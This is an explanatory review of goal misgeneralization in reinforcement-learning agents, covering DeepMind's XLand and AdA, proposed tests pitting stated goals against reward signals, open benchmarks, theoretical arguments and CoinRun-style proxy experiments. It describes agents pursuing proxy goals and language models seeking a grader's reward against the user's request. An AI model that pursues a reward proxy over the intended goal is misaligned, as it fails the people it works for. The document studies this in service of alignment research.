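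Raising just one of the 32,768 activations at that layer was often enough to send the agent to a place the researchers chose, though they couldn't send it everywhere. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track where it is. The agent was also more likely to go for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for path length. This looks more like an attraction triggered by seeing cheese nearby than a calculation of how long it takes to get there.

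*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of edits to a network put it into states that don't arise naturally. This can be harmless, but it can also produce behaviour that is weak evidence of how the network normally works. Setting one activation to a large value by hand is more likely to cause this problem than copying activity from another maze.

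The maze and Sokoban agents each had one fixed training goal. *STAGE* (2026) is closer to XLand because it examines OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot according to written instructions. Using a probe, the researchers could decode the target object from the model's activity. In 100 cases, they copied in activity from an instruction that named a different target. The robot's action moved closer to the right one for the new target in only 37 cases, and on average it moved slightly further away. The researchers call this check preliminary, and it covers only one layer, but it shows that editing a goal that a probe can decode may not change a robot's actions to match.

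The three-cube puzzle would be a good place for such a test in XLand. While the agent is still rearranging the cubes, researchers could copy in the GOAT activity that marks a rewarding state, recorded when the same goal was fulfilled. If the agent stopped with the cubes in the wrong places, that would be strong evidence that it uses this activity to decide when it is done. If it carried on, it might rely on something else to decide when to stop, or the edit might have missed part of what the network uses.

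## Adaptive agents that discover hidden rules

The first XLand agents faced the same physics in every task. In 2023, DeepMind presented AdA (Adaptive Agent) and XLand 2.0, a version of XLand in which combining objects has different effects in different tasks. AdA often has to discover these effects by experiment, and it usually gets several attempts at each task.

### Production rules

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* defines a production rule as a condition and a list of new objects, which may be empty. As soon as the condition holds, the objects named in it disappear and the new ones appear. For example, a rule might turn a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they come near each other.

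The agent receives a description of the rules, but a task can hide parts of it. It can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that the rule exists. It can hide one object wherever that object appears in the rules. It can also hide the relation in a condition, so that the agent knows which objects matter but not whether to lift them, look at them or bring them together.

The generator builds each task backwards, first picking a goal and then adding one to four rules that the agent must trigger in sequence to obtain the objects in the goal. It also adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which can use up objects the agent needs and produce only distractors. Triggering every possible rule is therefore a bad strategy, because one wrong combination can make the task impossible until the world resets.

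DeepMind estimates that there are at least 10^40 possible tasks, but the goals are much simpler than in the original grammar. Each goal is a single relation or its negation, with no "and" or "or". The coloured floors are gone, and "touching" is a new relation. With twelve kinds of object, there are 500 or so single-player goals by a rough count, compared with more than 10^18 goals in the first XLand. The two-player games are all cooperative, with the same goal for both players. Compared with its predecessor, XLand 2.0 therefore has much more variety in how the world works but much less in what the agent has to achieve.

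### One task over three trials

In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of DeepMind's hand-designed test tasks, the agent has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys objects the agent needs.

In this example, which uses invented objects and times, an agent gets three trials. When they are near each other, a yellow sphere and a purple pyramid turn into a black cube, and a yellow sphere and a black sphere vanish. A trial lasts 30 seconds, or 225 steps, and the best achievable reward is about 180.

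| Trial | What the agent does | Reward | Share of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries the yellow sphere to the black sphere. Both vanish, and it can no longer make the cube. | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | Carries the yellow sphere to the purple pyramid and picks up the black cube after 20 seconds. | 75 | 42% |
| 3 | Goes straight to the yellow sphere and has the cube after 8 seconds. | 165 | 92% |

The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory. Without memory, it would be as likely to choose the wrong pair in the third trial as in the first. Remembering where things are also helps, because only the direction the agent faces at the start changes between trials.

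AdA's recorded behaviour on this task follows the same pattern. With one or two trials, it tries combinations and either solves the task or reaches a dead end. With more trials, it collects the right objects by shorter routes. With eight, its reward in the last trial is close to that of a copy of AdA trained on DeepMind's hand-designed tasks.

### How AdA learns to adapt

A training episode consists of one to six trials of the same task, each 10 to 40 seconds long. AdA keeps its memory from trial to trial until a new episode begins. Training adjusts the weights to raise the reward over the whole episode, which favours networks that use what earlier trials revealed. This is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, in which slow changes to the weights produce a network that learns quickly through its memory. The weights stay fixed during testing, so all of AdA's improvement then is in-context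 adaptation.

AdA's memory is a Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. A Transformer can look up individual moments from its past, whereas a plain recurrent network compresses everything into a running summary. AdA's memory reaches back up to 1,800 steps, the length of the longest training episode. In DeepMind's comparison, a plain recurrent network could not adapt, but letting it look up stored moments as well closed most of the gap with the Transformer.

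The curriculum keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. It ranks tasks by how wrong the agent's predictions of its own reward are in the last trial. The error at each step is

$$\left| r_t + \gamma \hat v_{t+1} - \hat v_t \right|,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\hat v_t$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come. If the agent expects to get the black cube but triggers a dead end, its estimate suddenly drops and the error is large. On tasks that it always or never solves, it has little to be wrong about, so these tasks leave the archive. DeepMind looks only at the last trial because surprises in earlier trials may just mean that the agent is exploring. This curriculum did better than an extended version of the first XLand's filter, especially with many trials, and both did much better than picking tasks at random. Like that filter, it does not check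 whether a task separates the stated goal from a proxy.

Like the later generations of XLand agents, AdA starts training with distillation, in this case from a smaller agent trained beforehand. A Transformer with 265 million parameters did much worse than one with 23 million without distillation, but clearly better with it. The main single-player AdA has 353 million parameters in total and trained for 100 billion steps.

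### What more trials achieve

DeepMind tested AdA on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with worlds and games that it had kept out of training. The score is the reward in the last trial, relative to the best that a copy of AdA achieved after fine-tuning on the test tasks:

$$\text{score}(k) = \frac{\text{reward in trial } k \text{ of an episode with } k \text{ trials}}{\text{best last-trial reward of the fine-tuned copy}}$$

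AdA improved with more trials on over 80% of the tasks. Going from one trial to two helped most, but scores kept rising up to 13 trials, more than twice as many as in any training episode. Larger networks and longer memories increased scores further, particularly when there were many trials. Agents with a longer memory that trained on up to 24 trials continued to improve in episodes of more than 30 minutes.

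With only one trial, AdA scored as well as an agent trained exclusively on single trials, so learning to adapt did not reduce its zero-shot performance.

AdA also earned the same reward in the first trial whether it had one trial in total or eight, although it can see how many remain. An agent that planned its experiments would sometimes sacrifice early reward for information. Suppose a familiar combination reliably earns 100 per trial, while an untested one has a 20% chance of earning 250 and otherwise earns nothing. The untested combination earns only 50 on average, so it is the worse choice in a single trial. With eight trials, trying it first gives up 50 on average but adds an average of 0.2 × 7 × 150 = 210 over the remaining seven. DeepMind suggests that such sacrifices may not increase total reward in XLand 2.0, or that training discouraged them by discounting later rewards. Either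 way, the paper's phrase "hypothesis-driven exploration" may overstate what AdA does. It could be following a simpler rule, such as trying combinations until one earns reward, repeating what worked and avoiding what destroyed a useful object.

A separate version of AdA trained partly on two-player tasks and, given more trials, improved on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In one probe, a wall separated two copies of the agent, which had to pass objects over it in a certain order. They became faster at this over several trials.

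### The comparison with human players

DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed single-player tasks. The players first practised on 23 other tasks. Because people remember earlier episodes, each player did each task for only one episode, which had one, two, three, five or eight trials. About 19 people played each combination of task and number of trials.

The median scores of both AdA and the human players rose with more trials, and AdA's rose at least as fast. This supports DeepMind's claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale, at least on these tasks. It doesn't show that AdA is better than people, because the players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, although they saw a sharper image than the agent did and read the rules at leisure before each trial.

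On some tasks, only AdA or only the human players succeeded. Small Workstation, All Rules Visible requires the player to combine eight objects on a high plateau without knocking any off. AdA could solve it and the human players could not, probably because it takes very precise control. In Spacer Tool, the player has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either of them destroys it. People worked out that they could push the objects with a third one, but AdA did not. XLand's generator almost never produces situations that require this.

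Demonstrations didn't help with Spacer Tool either. DeepMind let an expert human player control the avatar in the first trial while AdA's memory recorded what happened, and then handed control to AdA. AdA then did almost perfectly in two of the six tasks tested this way, but it kept failing in Spacer Tool and two others. Its failure in Spacer Tool is better evidence of a missing ability than of a wrong goal, even though a person who understood the goal would probably have copied the trick after seeing it once. A copy of AdA fine-tuned on the hand-designed tasks couldn't solve Spacer Tool either.

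### 200 million tasks against 25 billion

After the first XLand results, Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner called in *Proposal* for experiments on how the computing power an agent needs grows with the complexity of its tasks. One reader asked how much training a given increase in the diversity of problems could replace. DeepMind's comparison of task pools gives a partial answer.

DeepMind trained agents with two sizes of Transformer, 23 million and 75 million parameters, on each of two pools, one of 200 million tasks (4,000 worlds times 50,000 games) and one of 25 billion (50,000 worlds times 500,000 games). Every agent trained for 25 billion steps. Both sizes scored higher on held-out tasks when trained on the larger pool, especially at the 20th percentile. The gap was wider for the larger network, which suggests that large networks are more prone to overfitting a small pool.

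None of these agents came close to training on every task in its pool. Each accepted task ran for 30 episodes. Even if every episode had been a single trial of the minimum length, 75 steps, an agent could have trained on at most 11 million tasks. With typical lengths, the number is closer to one million. The agents therefore benefited from more varied worlds and games rather than from training on billions of tasks. A million tasks is about 250 per world in the small pool but only about 20 per world in the large one, so memorising a world's layout helps much less in the large pool.

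A second experiment supports this interpretation. DeepMind replaced the 4,000 worlds with a single empty room and 5,000 starting arrangements of objects, so the number of tasks hardly changed. In the empty room, networks with more than 42 million Transformer parameters did worse than smaller ones, while in the varied worlds performance kept improving up to 75 million, the largest size tested. The two groups of networks had different teachers, which may explain some of the difference.

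Both pools draw on the same small set of goals, so this comparison can't show whether more varied goals would help. Like the ablations of the first XLand agents, it measures only reward, not whether agents pursue the stated goal or a proxy.

### Does AdA learn means or ends?

AdA receives the stated goal as input at every step of every trial, so it only has to discover how to achieve it: which objects to combine, what to avoid and where things are.

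But unlike the first XLand agent, AdA sees its reward. The reward from the previous step appears in three of AdA's inputs, two of them left over from an older format. AdA also trains to predict its rewards several steps ahead. Reward and the stated goal always coincide here too, so the test scores can't show whether AdA tries to fulfil the goal or to raise the reward signal.

A proxy goal could also go unnoticed when the agent can see its reward. Suppose an agent tends to misread its goal and goes to the wrong object. After one trial without reward, it can try something else, and its score may be excellent by the fifth trial. High scores after several trials are therefore weaker evidence that an agent pursues the stated goal than high scores on the first trial.

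One pair of probes may show this happening. They resemble the two cube tasks from the first XLand, here with the black cube on the left and the yellow cube on the right. When the goal was the yellow cube, AdA tended to go to the black one, a dead end. With only a few trials, it scored lower than when the goal was the black cube. After a demonstration, it went to the yellow cube in the second trial.

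DeepMind suggests that AdA acquired a bias in training towards black cubes or towards objects on the left. Swapping the cubes' positions would show which. In the original task, neither cube is visible when the agent has to choose a path, so AdA may have forgotten where the yellow cube was and fallen back on a habit. Another test could keep both cubes in view. If AdA still went to the black cube, it would look much more like an agent pursuing a proxy goal. The demonstration doesn't settle the question, because it reveals both the way to the yellow cube and the reward for reaching it.

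### Separating the stated goal from the reward signal

Researchers could find out which of the two AdA pursues by making them conflict. The agent stands between a purple sphere and a black cube, with both in view and no production rules. Its goal is to hold the purple sphere. In the first trial, the researchers control the avatar and hold each object for the same length of time, so that the agent's memory contains the consequences of holding each. The agent then plays four trials on its own. The weights stay fixed, and the researchers change only the reward signal that the agent sees, in all three places where it appears.

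| Reward signal | Agent pursuing the stated goal | Agent pursuing the reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 while the avatar holds the purple sphere | Keeps the purple sphere | Keeps the purple sphere |
| Always 0 | Keeps the purple sphere | Has no reason to prefer either object, and may try other things |
| 1 while the avatar holds the black cube | Keeps the purple sphere | Keeps the black cube |

The test should be repeated with the colours and sides swapped, because AdA tends to go for the black cube. The result would still be hard to interpret, because in training the reward signal always showed correctly whether the goal held. If the signal stays at 0 while AdA holds the purple sphere, even an agent pursuing the stated goal might conclude that it has misidentified the object and look for another. Since goal and reward never conflicted in training, the network also didn't have to learn to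 follow one over the other, and AdA might follow the goal in some situations and the reward in others.

Nobody appears to have published such a test of AdA, or of any agent trained in a similar environment. The closest work is on language models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) includes tasks in which a user asks for one thing, such as an even number, and a grader is said to reward the opposite, such as an odd one. The size of the effect depended on where in the prompt the conflict appeared. When it appeared in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was more likely to recognise it as a test and go against the grader. One model also followed all kinds of instructions less well late in its reinforcement learning than early on. A weaker response to the stated reward may therefore reflect a general decline in following instructions, so a test of AdA needs a condition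 with no conflict.

In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave six language models records of earlier attempts and the reward for each. Flipping, randomising or omitting the rewards made almost no difference to how much the models improved, and shuffled or corrupted records worked as well as real ones. Improvement over several attempts is thus not enough to show that a model learns from reward. AdA may well be different, because its training rewarded it for using whatever earlier trials revealed. But AdA can also see objects vanish and appear, so it might adapt to some extent without the reward signal. Setting that signal to 0 in the ordinary test tasks would be a simple way to find out.

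*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) pairs tasks for language-model agents so that the same course of action earns the same reward in both but is allowed in only one, for instance because the agent has wider permission there. A separate check shows whether the agent complied. An XLand version would change only the stated goal and keep the world and reward signal the same.

### Open successors to XLand

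Outsiders can't run these tests on AdA's own tasks because XLand isn't public. *XLand-MiniGrid* (Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) rebuilds XLand's rules and goals in a flat grid world that anyone can use. In one task, the agent must put a blue pyramid next to a purple square, which turns them into a red circle, and then place that circle near a green one. The benchmarks contain millions of tasks, each with up to 18 rules.

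By default, XLand-MiniGrid hides both the goal and the rules, so an agent has to discover both, with reward as its only clue to the goal. Nikulin and colleagues kept some types of goal out of training and tested their agent on 4,096 tasks with those goals, allowing 25 trials for each. It did much worse than on familiar types of goal, even in the simplest benchmark, which has no production rules. The agent seems to have learned to search among the types of goal it knew from training. If it had learned to seek whatever gives reward, it should have done better, unless it was poor at exploring.

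XLand-MiniGrid can also show the agent its goal and rules. In a preliminary experiment with both visible, an agent trained on 65,536 tasks and was then tested on 1,024 new ones. It could solve simple tasks, though not optimally, and its 20th percentile score was close to zero. Because researchers can show or hide the goal, XLand-MiniGrid would be a good environment for testing whether an agent follows the stated goal or the reward signal.

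*XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024) used the same environment to record the complete learning histories of agents on 28,876 tasks. Algorithm distillation trains a network to predict the next action in such a history, in the hope that it will learn to improve as the recorded agents did. The network is not itself trained to maximise reward, so any adaptation comes from imitating agents that were. On 1,024 new tasks from the simplest benchmark, its average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes, while the recorded agents had finished at about 0.9 on their own tasks. A second method failed even on the simplest tasks. Like the earlier MiniGrid experiments, these experiments measured only return, so they don't show what an agent was trying to do when it failed.

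*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to measuring a goal separately from the score. The researchers generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks in which an agent controls the motors and thrusters of a different machine each time. The goal is always to make the green shape touch the blue one without touching a red one. After 5 billion steps of training, the agent could solve most of the small hand-designed levels zero-shot, fewer of the medium ones, and few of the large ones.

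In a further test, Matthews and colleagues put the blue shape out of reach at the top of the level and measured whether the agent moved its machine underneath it. The agent did so reliably with a car and a machine driven by thrusters, less reliably with a snake, and least reliably with 2,000 random machines. The agent therefore heads for the blue shape even when it can't succeed. But training had also given it a small reward for moving closer to the blue shape, so an agent with only the proxy goal "get closer" would behave the same way.

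A level called Car-Ramp separates the two better. The car has to drive away from the target first to gain enough speed to jump a gap, which loses it some of the reward for getting closer. The general agent reached the target in about 5% of its attempts without any training on the level, while an agent trained only on Car-Ramp never reached it in a billion steps. A little fine-tuning then made the general agent reliable. Those early successes show that it doesn't always drive straight at the target. In the other 95% of attempts, it may have driven straight at the target or backed up too little to clear the gap. Recording which way the car first moved would distinguish a proxy goal from a lack of skill.

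## Arguments about whether more tasks select the intended goal

Some people expect training on more tasks to make agents pursue the intended goal, while others expect agents to learn a collection of heuristics instead. No experiments have settled the question, so both groups have relied mainly on arguments about what training favours.

### One rule or many habits

According to the simplicity argument, training is more likely to produce the single rule "fulfil the stated goal" than a separate habit for each of the roughly 700,000 games an XLand agent played, because the single rule takes up less of the network.

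Ngo, Chan and Mindermann apply this reasoning to the scope of goals in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A goal with fewer restrictions, such as "follow instructions", may be easier for a network to represent than "follow instructions in English". For example, OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French. They expect more capable systems to learn broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that apply in a wide range of contexts.

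Thane Ruthenis goes further in *In defense of wrapper minds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. A wrapper-mind is an agent in which one fixed goal directs everything else. Ruthenis argues that sufficiently varied training should produce something close to one:

1. No collection of heuristics that fits in the agent's memory can cover every situation.
2. The agent therefore has to work out new heuristics as it goes along, which requires some kind of heuristic generator.
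3. Training strengthens this generator only when its heuristics earn reward, so the generator comes to serve whatever training rewards.
4. Old heuristics fail in new surroundings, so the generator must be able to overrule them.

An agent in an unfamiliar game would thus derive its aims for that game from a lasting one. It would explore, learn the rules, work out what winning requires and pursue that. Ruthenis expects the lasting aim to get closer to the rewarded one as training becomes more varied, though not to match it exactly.

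Limited memory is a weaker constraint than it sounds. A network the size of AdA, with 353 million parameters, could use about 500 of them for each of 700,000 games. A habit such as "bring together the two things named in the predicate" would also work in many games, including new ones. The alternative to the single rule may therefore be a few dozen habits that use the goal as an input, not hundreds of thousands. The rule "fulfil the stated goal" also takes more memory than its wording suggests, because the network has to store how to recognise each predicate and how to make it true.

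Even if simplicity favours broad goals, it may not favour the intended one. "Go to whatever the goal names" applies just as widely as the intended goal and is probably simpler. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann treat whether a goal is broad and whether it is the intended one as separate questions. They expect a wider range of tasks to break many of the coincidences between reward and other features of the environment, but think some might remain. For example, many real-world tasks require resources, so training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them.

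### Reinforcing whatever worked

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the subroutines in its network that recognise trash, look for it and put it away, but doesn't have to make the agent value the reward itself. Shard theory, which Turner helped to develop, describes an agent's values as a collection of such influences on its decisions, each active in certain contexts.

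The XLand agents' habit of tagging other players could have arisen this way. Suppose an agent needs a yellow sphere that another player is carrying. It tags the player, takes the sphere and earns a reward, and training makes it more likely to tag anyone who holds an object from its goal. The update doesn't record why tagging helped. If tagging backfires in only a few later games, the agent will probably keep the habit.

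Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) gives a reason to build agents that work like this. In a fully factored agent, the world model, planner and reward function are separate, so one can replace the reward function without changing the other two. In a learned policy, goals and skills are entangled, and a policy trained for one reward function may be very bad for another. But a factored agent has to plan at every step, which takes a lot of computation. XLand agents choose among 2,100 actions, so an exhaustive search three steps ahead, or 0.4 seconds of play, would have to compare more than nine billion sequences. A learned policy does most of the computation during training and then chooses each action with a single pass through the network.

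XLand's agents fall between the two designs. Changing their goal input changes their behavior without retraining, as it would in a factored agent. But this works only for goals the grammar can express, and the agents' skills may serve some of those goals much better than others.

### Where the arguments meet

Millidge's argument is conditional, because *Orthogonality is expensive* describes learned policies as a good trade-off for one task or a small range of similar tasks. As the range grows, stored answers cover less of it, and working out answers on the spot becomes worthwhile. This is close to Ruthenis's first two steps. Both sides can agree that varied training favours some machinery for handling new situations, but they disagree about what directs that machinery.

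In the discussion of Ruthenis's post, critics suggested that this machinery could be a general tool that the agent uses for whatever goal it has at the moment. Human planning seems to work this way, since people plan for many purposes and rarely to pass on their genes. One reply used the simplicity argument against an overall goal, arguing that an agent that comes up with "win this game of Go" when it sees a Go board doesn't also need to store an overall goal, and leaving it out saves space.

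Ruthenis replied that nothing in training would favour building a tool for other ends, and that training would redirect or remove one that served them. This only works if the agent's behaviour reveals which ends the tool serves, because training can't reinforce an action that the agent never tries. The critics doubted that the agent's behaviour would reveal this often enough.

XLand avoids part of the dispute because the agent receives its goal as an input. The agent can pursue a new goal in every episode without storing a lasting one, as long as it acts on the goal it is given. Whether it acts on exactly that goal or on a substitute is still uncertain. Ruthenis expects more varied training to bring the substitute closer to the intended goal. One critic saw no strong reason to assume this, and doubted that the gap would close within a feasible number of episodes. The critic also objected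 that the claim risks becoming empty, because no failure could count against it if "diverse enough" means "diverse enough to produce the intended goal".

### What a general agent must know

The case for general agents has a firmer basis when it comes to knowledge. Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025), in *General agents need world models*, proved that an agent which succeeds at enough different goals must have learned how its world works. With Alexis Bellot, they also published the result as *General agents contain world models*. The theorem makes these assumptions:

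- The world has finitely many states and at least two actions. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act randomly.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "push the gate at some point, then have it open at the next step", or several such sequences joined by "or". Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.
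- For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain outcome. From the policy alone, one can then compute an estimate $\hat p$ with an error of at most

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For any δ below 1, the error shrinks as the agent masters deeper goals, so even an agent far short of the best possible success rate must have an accurate model if it can handle deep enough goals. For n = 1, the bound is useless. Richens and colleagues also prove that if all of an agent's goals concern the very next step, its policy can be perfect without revealing anything about these probabilities.

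The extraction works by offering the agent a choice between two bets. In an invented example, pushing a gate opens it with probability 0.7, and the gate closes again after each push. The agent has learned this probability, but we don't know it. We give the agent the goal "either turn left first and then open the gate at most k times in five pushes, or turn right first and then open it more than k times in five pushes". The agent can't influence how often a push succeeds, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome, and its first move reveals which one that is.

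| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 99.8% | Right |
| 1 | 3.1% | 96.9% | Right |
| 2 | 16.3% | 83.7% | Right |
| 3 | 47.2% | 52.8% | Right |
| 4 | 83.2% | 16.8% | Left |

The agent switches at k = 4, so our estimate is 4/5 = 0.8, which is off by 0.1. The goal has a depth of 11, with one subgoal for the first move and two for each push. If δ = 0, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.205, or at most 0.046 with 100 pushes. An agent with δ = 0.2 might already turn left at k = 3, because 47.2% is more than 80% of 52.8%. Our estimate would then be 0.6, which is also off by 0.1. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, we can build a model of the whole world without looking inside the network.

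Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those with 10,000. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's last assumption, but the procedure still worked. However, these agents were built to plan with an explicit world model. The experiment shows that the procedure can recover such a model, but it doesn't show that the procedure works on a network trained by trial and error.

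The original theorem doesn't cover XLand's agents, which see only what is in front of them and choose their actions partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended it to agents with both features. For agents that act randomly in a fully visible world, the proof requires δ to be below 1/2. Cifuentes also showed that an agent needs to master far fewer goals than the original required. But XLand's grammar can't express sequences, so its goals lack the depth the theorem relies on. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is false in a world with a chasm that an agent can't climb out of.

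### Why the theorem leaves the goal open

The extraction procedure takes the agent's goal as given. In the gate example, we assumed that the agent was betting on how often the gate would open. Richens and colleagues compare the procedure with two better-known problems. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. The extraction procedure derives a world model from a policy and a goal.

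Suppose a lamp lights up whenever the gate opens, and a second agent takes "open the gate" to mean "light the lamp". It faces the same odds as the first agent, so it also switches at k = 4 and we get the same estimate. Both agents satisfy the theorem, and the procedure cannot distinguish them.

If the lamp lights up only half the time the gate opens, each push lights it with probability 0.35, and the second agent switches at k = 2. There it turns left, which fulfils the stated goal 16.3% of the time, although turning right would do so 83.7% of the time. Its δ is therefore at least 0.8, and the theorem's error bound rises from 0.205 to at least 0.46. The guarantee gets weaker the more the proxy lowers the agent's success on the stated goals, so for an agent with a proxy it is strong only where the proxy makes little difference to that success.

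The theorem doesn't show whether an agent plans, either. Richens and colleagues point out that they prove only that the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it for anything in particular. An enormous table with the best move for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem too. The result supports one part of the case for general agents, because heuristics that carry little information about the world can't achieve every one of these goals. But an accurate world model is just as useful for pursuing a proxy as for pursuing the intended goal.

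### The arithmetic of distinguishing tasks

How strongly training favours the intended goal over a proxy depends on how often the two conflict. Let N be the number of training tasks and e the share of them that are distinguishing tasks. On each of these, an agent with the proxy loses d, a share of the best possible return. On all other tasks it loses nothing, so its average loss is

$$\frac{eN \cdot d + (1-e)N \cdot 0}{N} = e\,d.$$

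The total number of tasks cancels out.

XLand's grammar shows how small e can be. The proxy "walk right up to any object in the goal" conflicts most clearly with goals like "see the purple sphere and don't be near it". The 424 predicates and negations can form about 89,500 consistent two-predicate options. Only nine of these, one for each object, require the agent to see an object without being near it. If a generator picked such options uniformly at random, e would be about 1/10,000. This is only a rough illustration, because DeepMind's generator didn't pick them uniformly and longer goals would change the figure.

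With e = 1/10,000 and d = 1, three million tasks contain 300 distinguishing ones and three billion contain 300,000, but the average loss is 0.0001 in both cases.

Whether such a small loss affects learning depends partly on how the training method uses it. XLand's population-based training could replace one agent with another only if the total score was more than 1% higher, so a 0.01% difference would not trigger a replacement. But the network's weights change in response to individual episodes, and in a distinguishing task the agent loses all the reward. XLand's agents averaged about 65 episodes per task, so 300 distinguishing tasks would provide about 19,500 episodes, roughly a sixth of the training DeepMind used to fine-tune an agent on a single new task. The other tasks don't necessarily outweigh these episodes, because once the agent correctly predicts its return on them, its successes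 there change the weights little. If nothing else favours the proxy, small but consistent updates against it can eventually remove it.

The number of tasks still matters in two ways. A pool of 1,000 tasks would have a 90% chance of containing none that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. A larger pool also contains more kinds of conflict between the two, which makes it harder for the agent to memorise a few exceptions and keep the proxy everywhere else. But spreading a fixed number of episodes over more tasks doesn't increase the expected number of episodes that penalise the proxy.

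The agent also has to try the alternative. Let w be the probability that it follows the proxy in a distinguishing task, so that its average loss is e·d·w. If a single adjustable number u determines this probability through $w = 1/(1+\exp(-u))$, the strength of the push against the proxy is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}(e\,d\,w) = e\,d\,w(1-w).$$

At w = 0.5, this is 0.25·e·d. At w = 0.999, it is about 250 times smaller, because an agent that nearly always walks up to the sphere rarely discovers that keeping its distance earns more reward. This is a numerical version of the critics' objection to Ruthenis. XLand's task filter can make the problem worse, because rejecting tasks on which the proxy fails lowers e.

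A small loss also has to compete with any advantage the proxy has elsewhere. Suppose that reading the goal more carefully costs the agent a share c of its return on every ordinary task, perhaps because it hesitates. The proxy then earns more on average if

$$(1-e)\,c > e\,d.$$

With e = 1/10,000 and d = 1, c only has to exceed 0.0001, which is 0.09 steps of a 900-step episode. Hesitating for one step every eleven episodes would exceed that. A better policy would read carefully without hesitating, but training may not find it.

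Designers can change this balance by raising e. If one task in a hundred required the agent to see an object without being near it, the average loss would be 0.01, and careful reading would be worth up to nine steps per episode. Training that selects levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible one, is meant to raise the share of such tasks automatically. Otherwise, designers have to think of the proxy first. Each proxy has its own e, which may be zero for a proxy nobody has thought of.

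## Experiments that separate the intended goal from a proxy

Researchers who build their own training tasks can decide how often a proxy conflicts with the intended goal. They can train an agent in worlds where the proxy always accompanies the goal, then test it in worlds where the two are separated and see which one it follows. DeepMind's tests of XLand never did this for a proxy chosen in advance, but several experiments in smaller environments did.

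### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues gave the first such demonstrations with deep reinforcement learning. Their best-known one uses CoinRun, a platform game from Procgen. The agent starts at the left end of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which ends the episode. The levels are procedurally generated, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps.

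In the test levels, the coin was in a random reachable place. The agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, usually straight past the coin. It had kept its skills, but training on varied levels had not taught it to seek the coin.

The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and larger shares reduced them further. Because an agent running to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, they also calculated how often it would touch an invisible coin. Even the agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin seems to have attracted it a little.

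Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and a pool of almost 100 million levels. The agent again ran to the end, and making the coin invisible hardly changed its reward. The failure therefore persisted with a pool a thousand times larger, although the agent may not have visited every level in it. Spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level prevented it, and the agent also collected coins further to the left, where it had never seen one in training.

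These experiments rule out "get the coin" as the first agents' goal, but they don't show that the agents had another goal. "Move right and avoid whatever is in the way" could equally be a heuristic. Langosco and colleagues tried their formal criterion for distinguishing a goal from a heuristic, but only on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. It gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness for paths that led to the correct square or to the square where the goal used to be, and 7% for paths that mostly wandered at random. The calculation needs a list of possible goals, which in the grid was every accessible square. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

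### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent learned with an actor-critic method, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. During training, these estimates help determine which actions to reinforce.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different parts of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent walked through it and kept going in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, even when that took it past the wall the critic had learned to value.

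This is a reason for caution about the value estimates in XLand's network, such as the one that rose when the agent glimpsed a yellow sphere. These estimates affect actions more directly than those in CoinRun, because GOAT uses them to choose between options. But even if they tracked the stated goal perfectly, the agent could still act in pursuit of a proxy.

### Corners, colours and keys

Three further environments tie the reward to other kinds of proxy:

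| Environment | Training | Test | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the upper right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | The agent goes to the corner |
| Maze with coloured objects | A yellow diagonal line earns the reward | The maze contains a red line and a yellow gem | The agent chooses the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys, and only opening a chest earns a reward | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chest |

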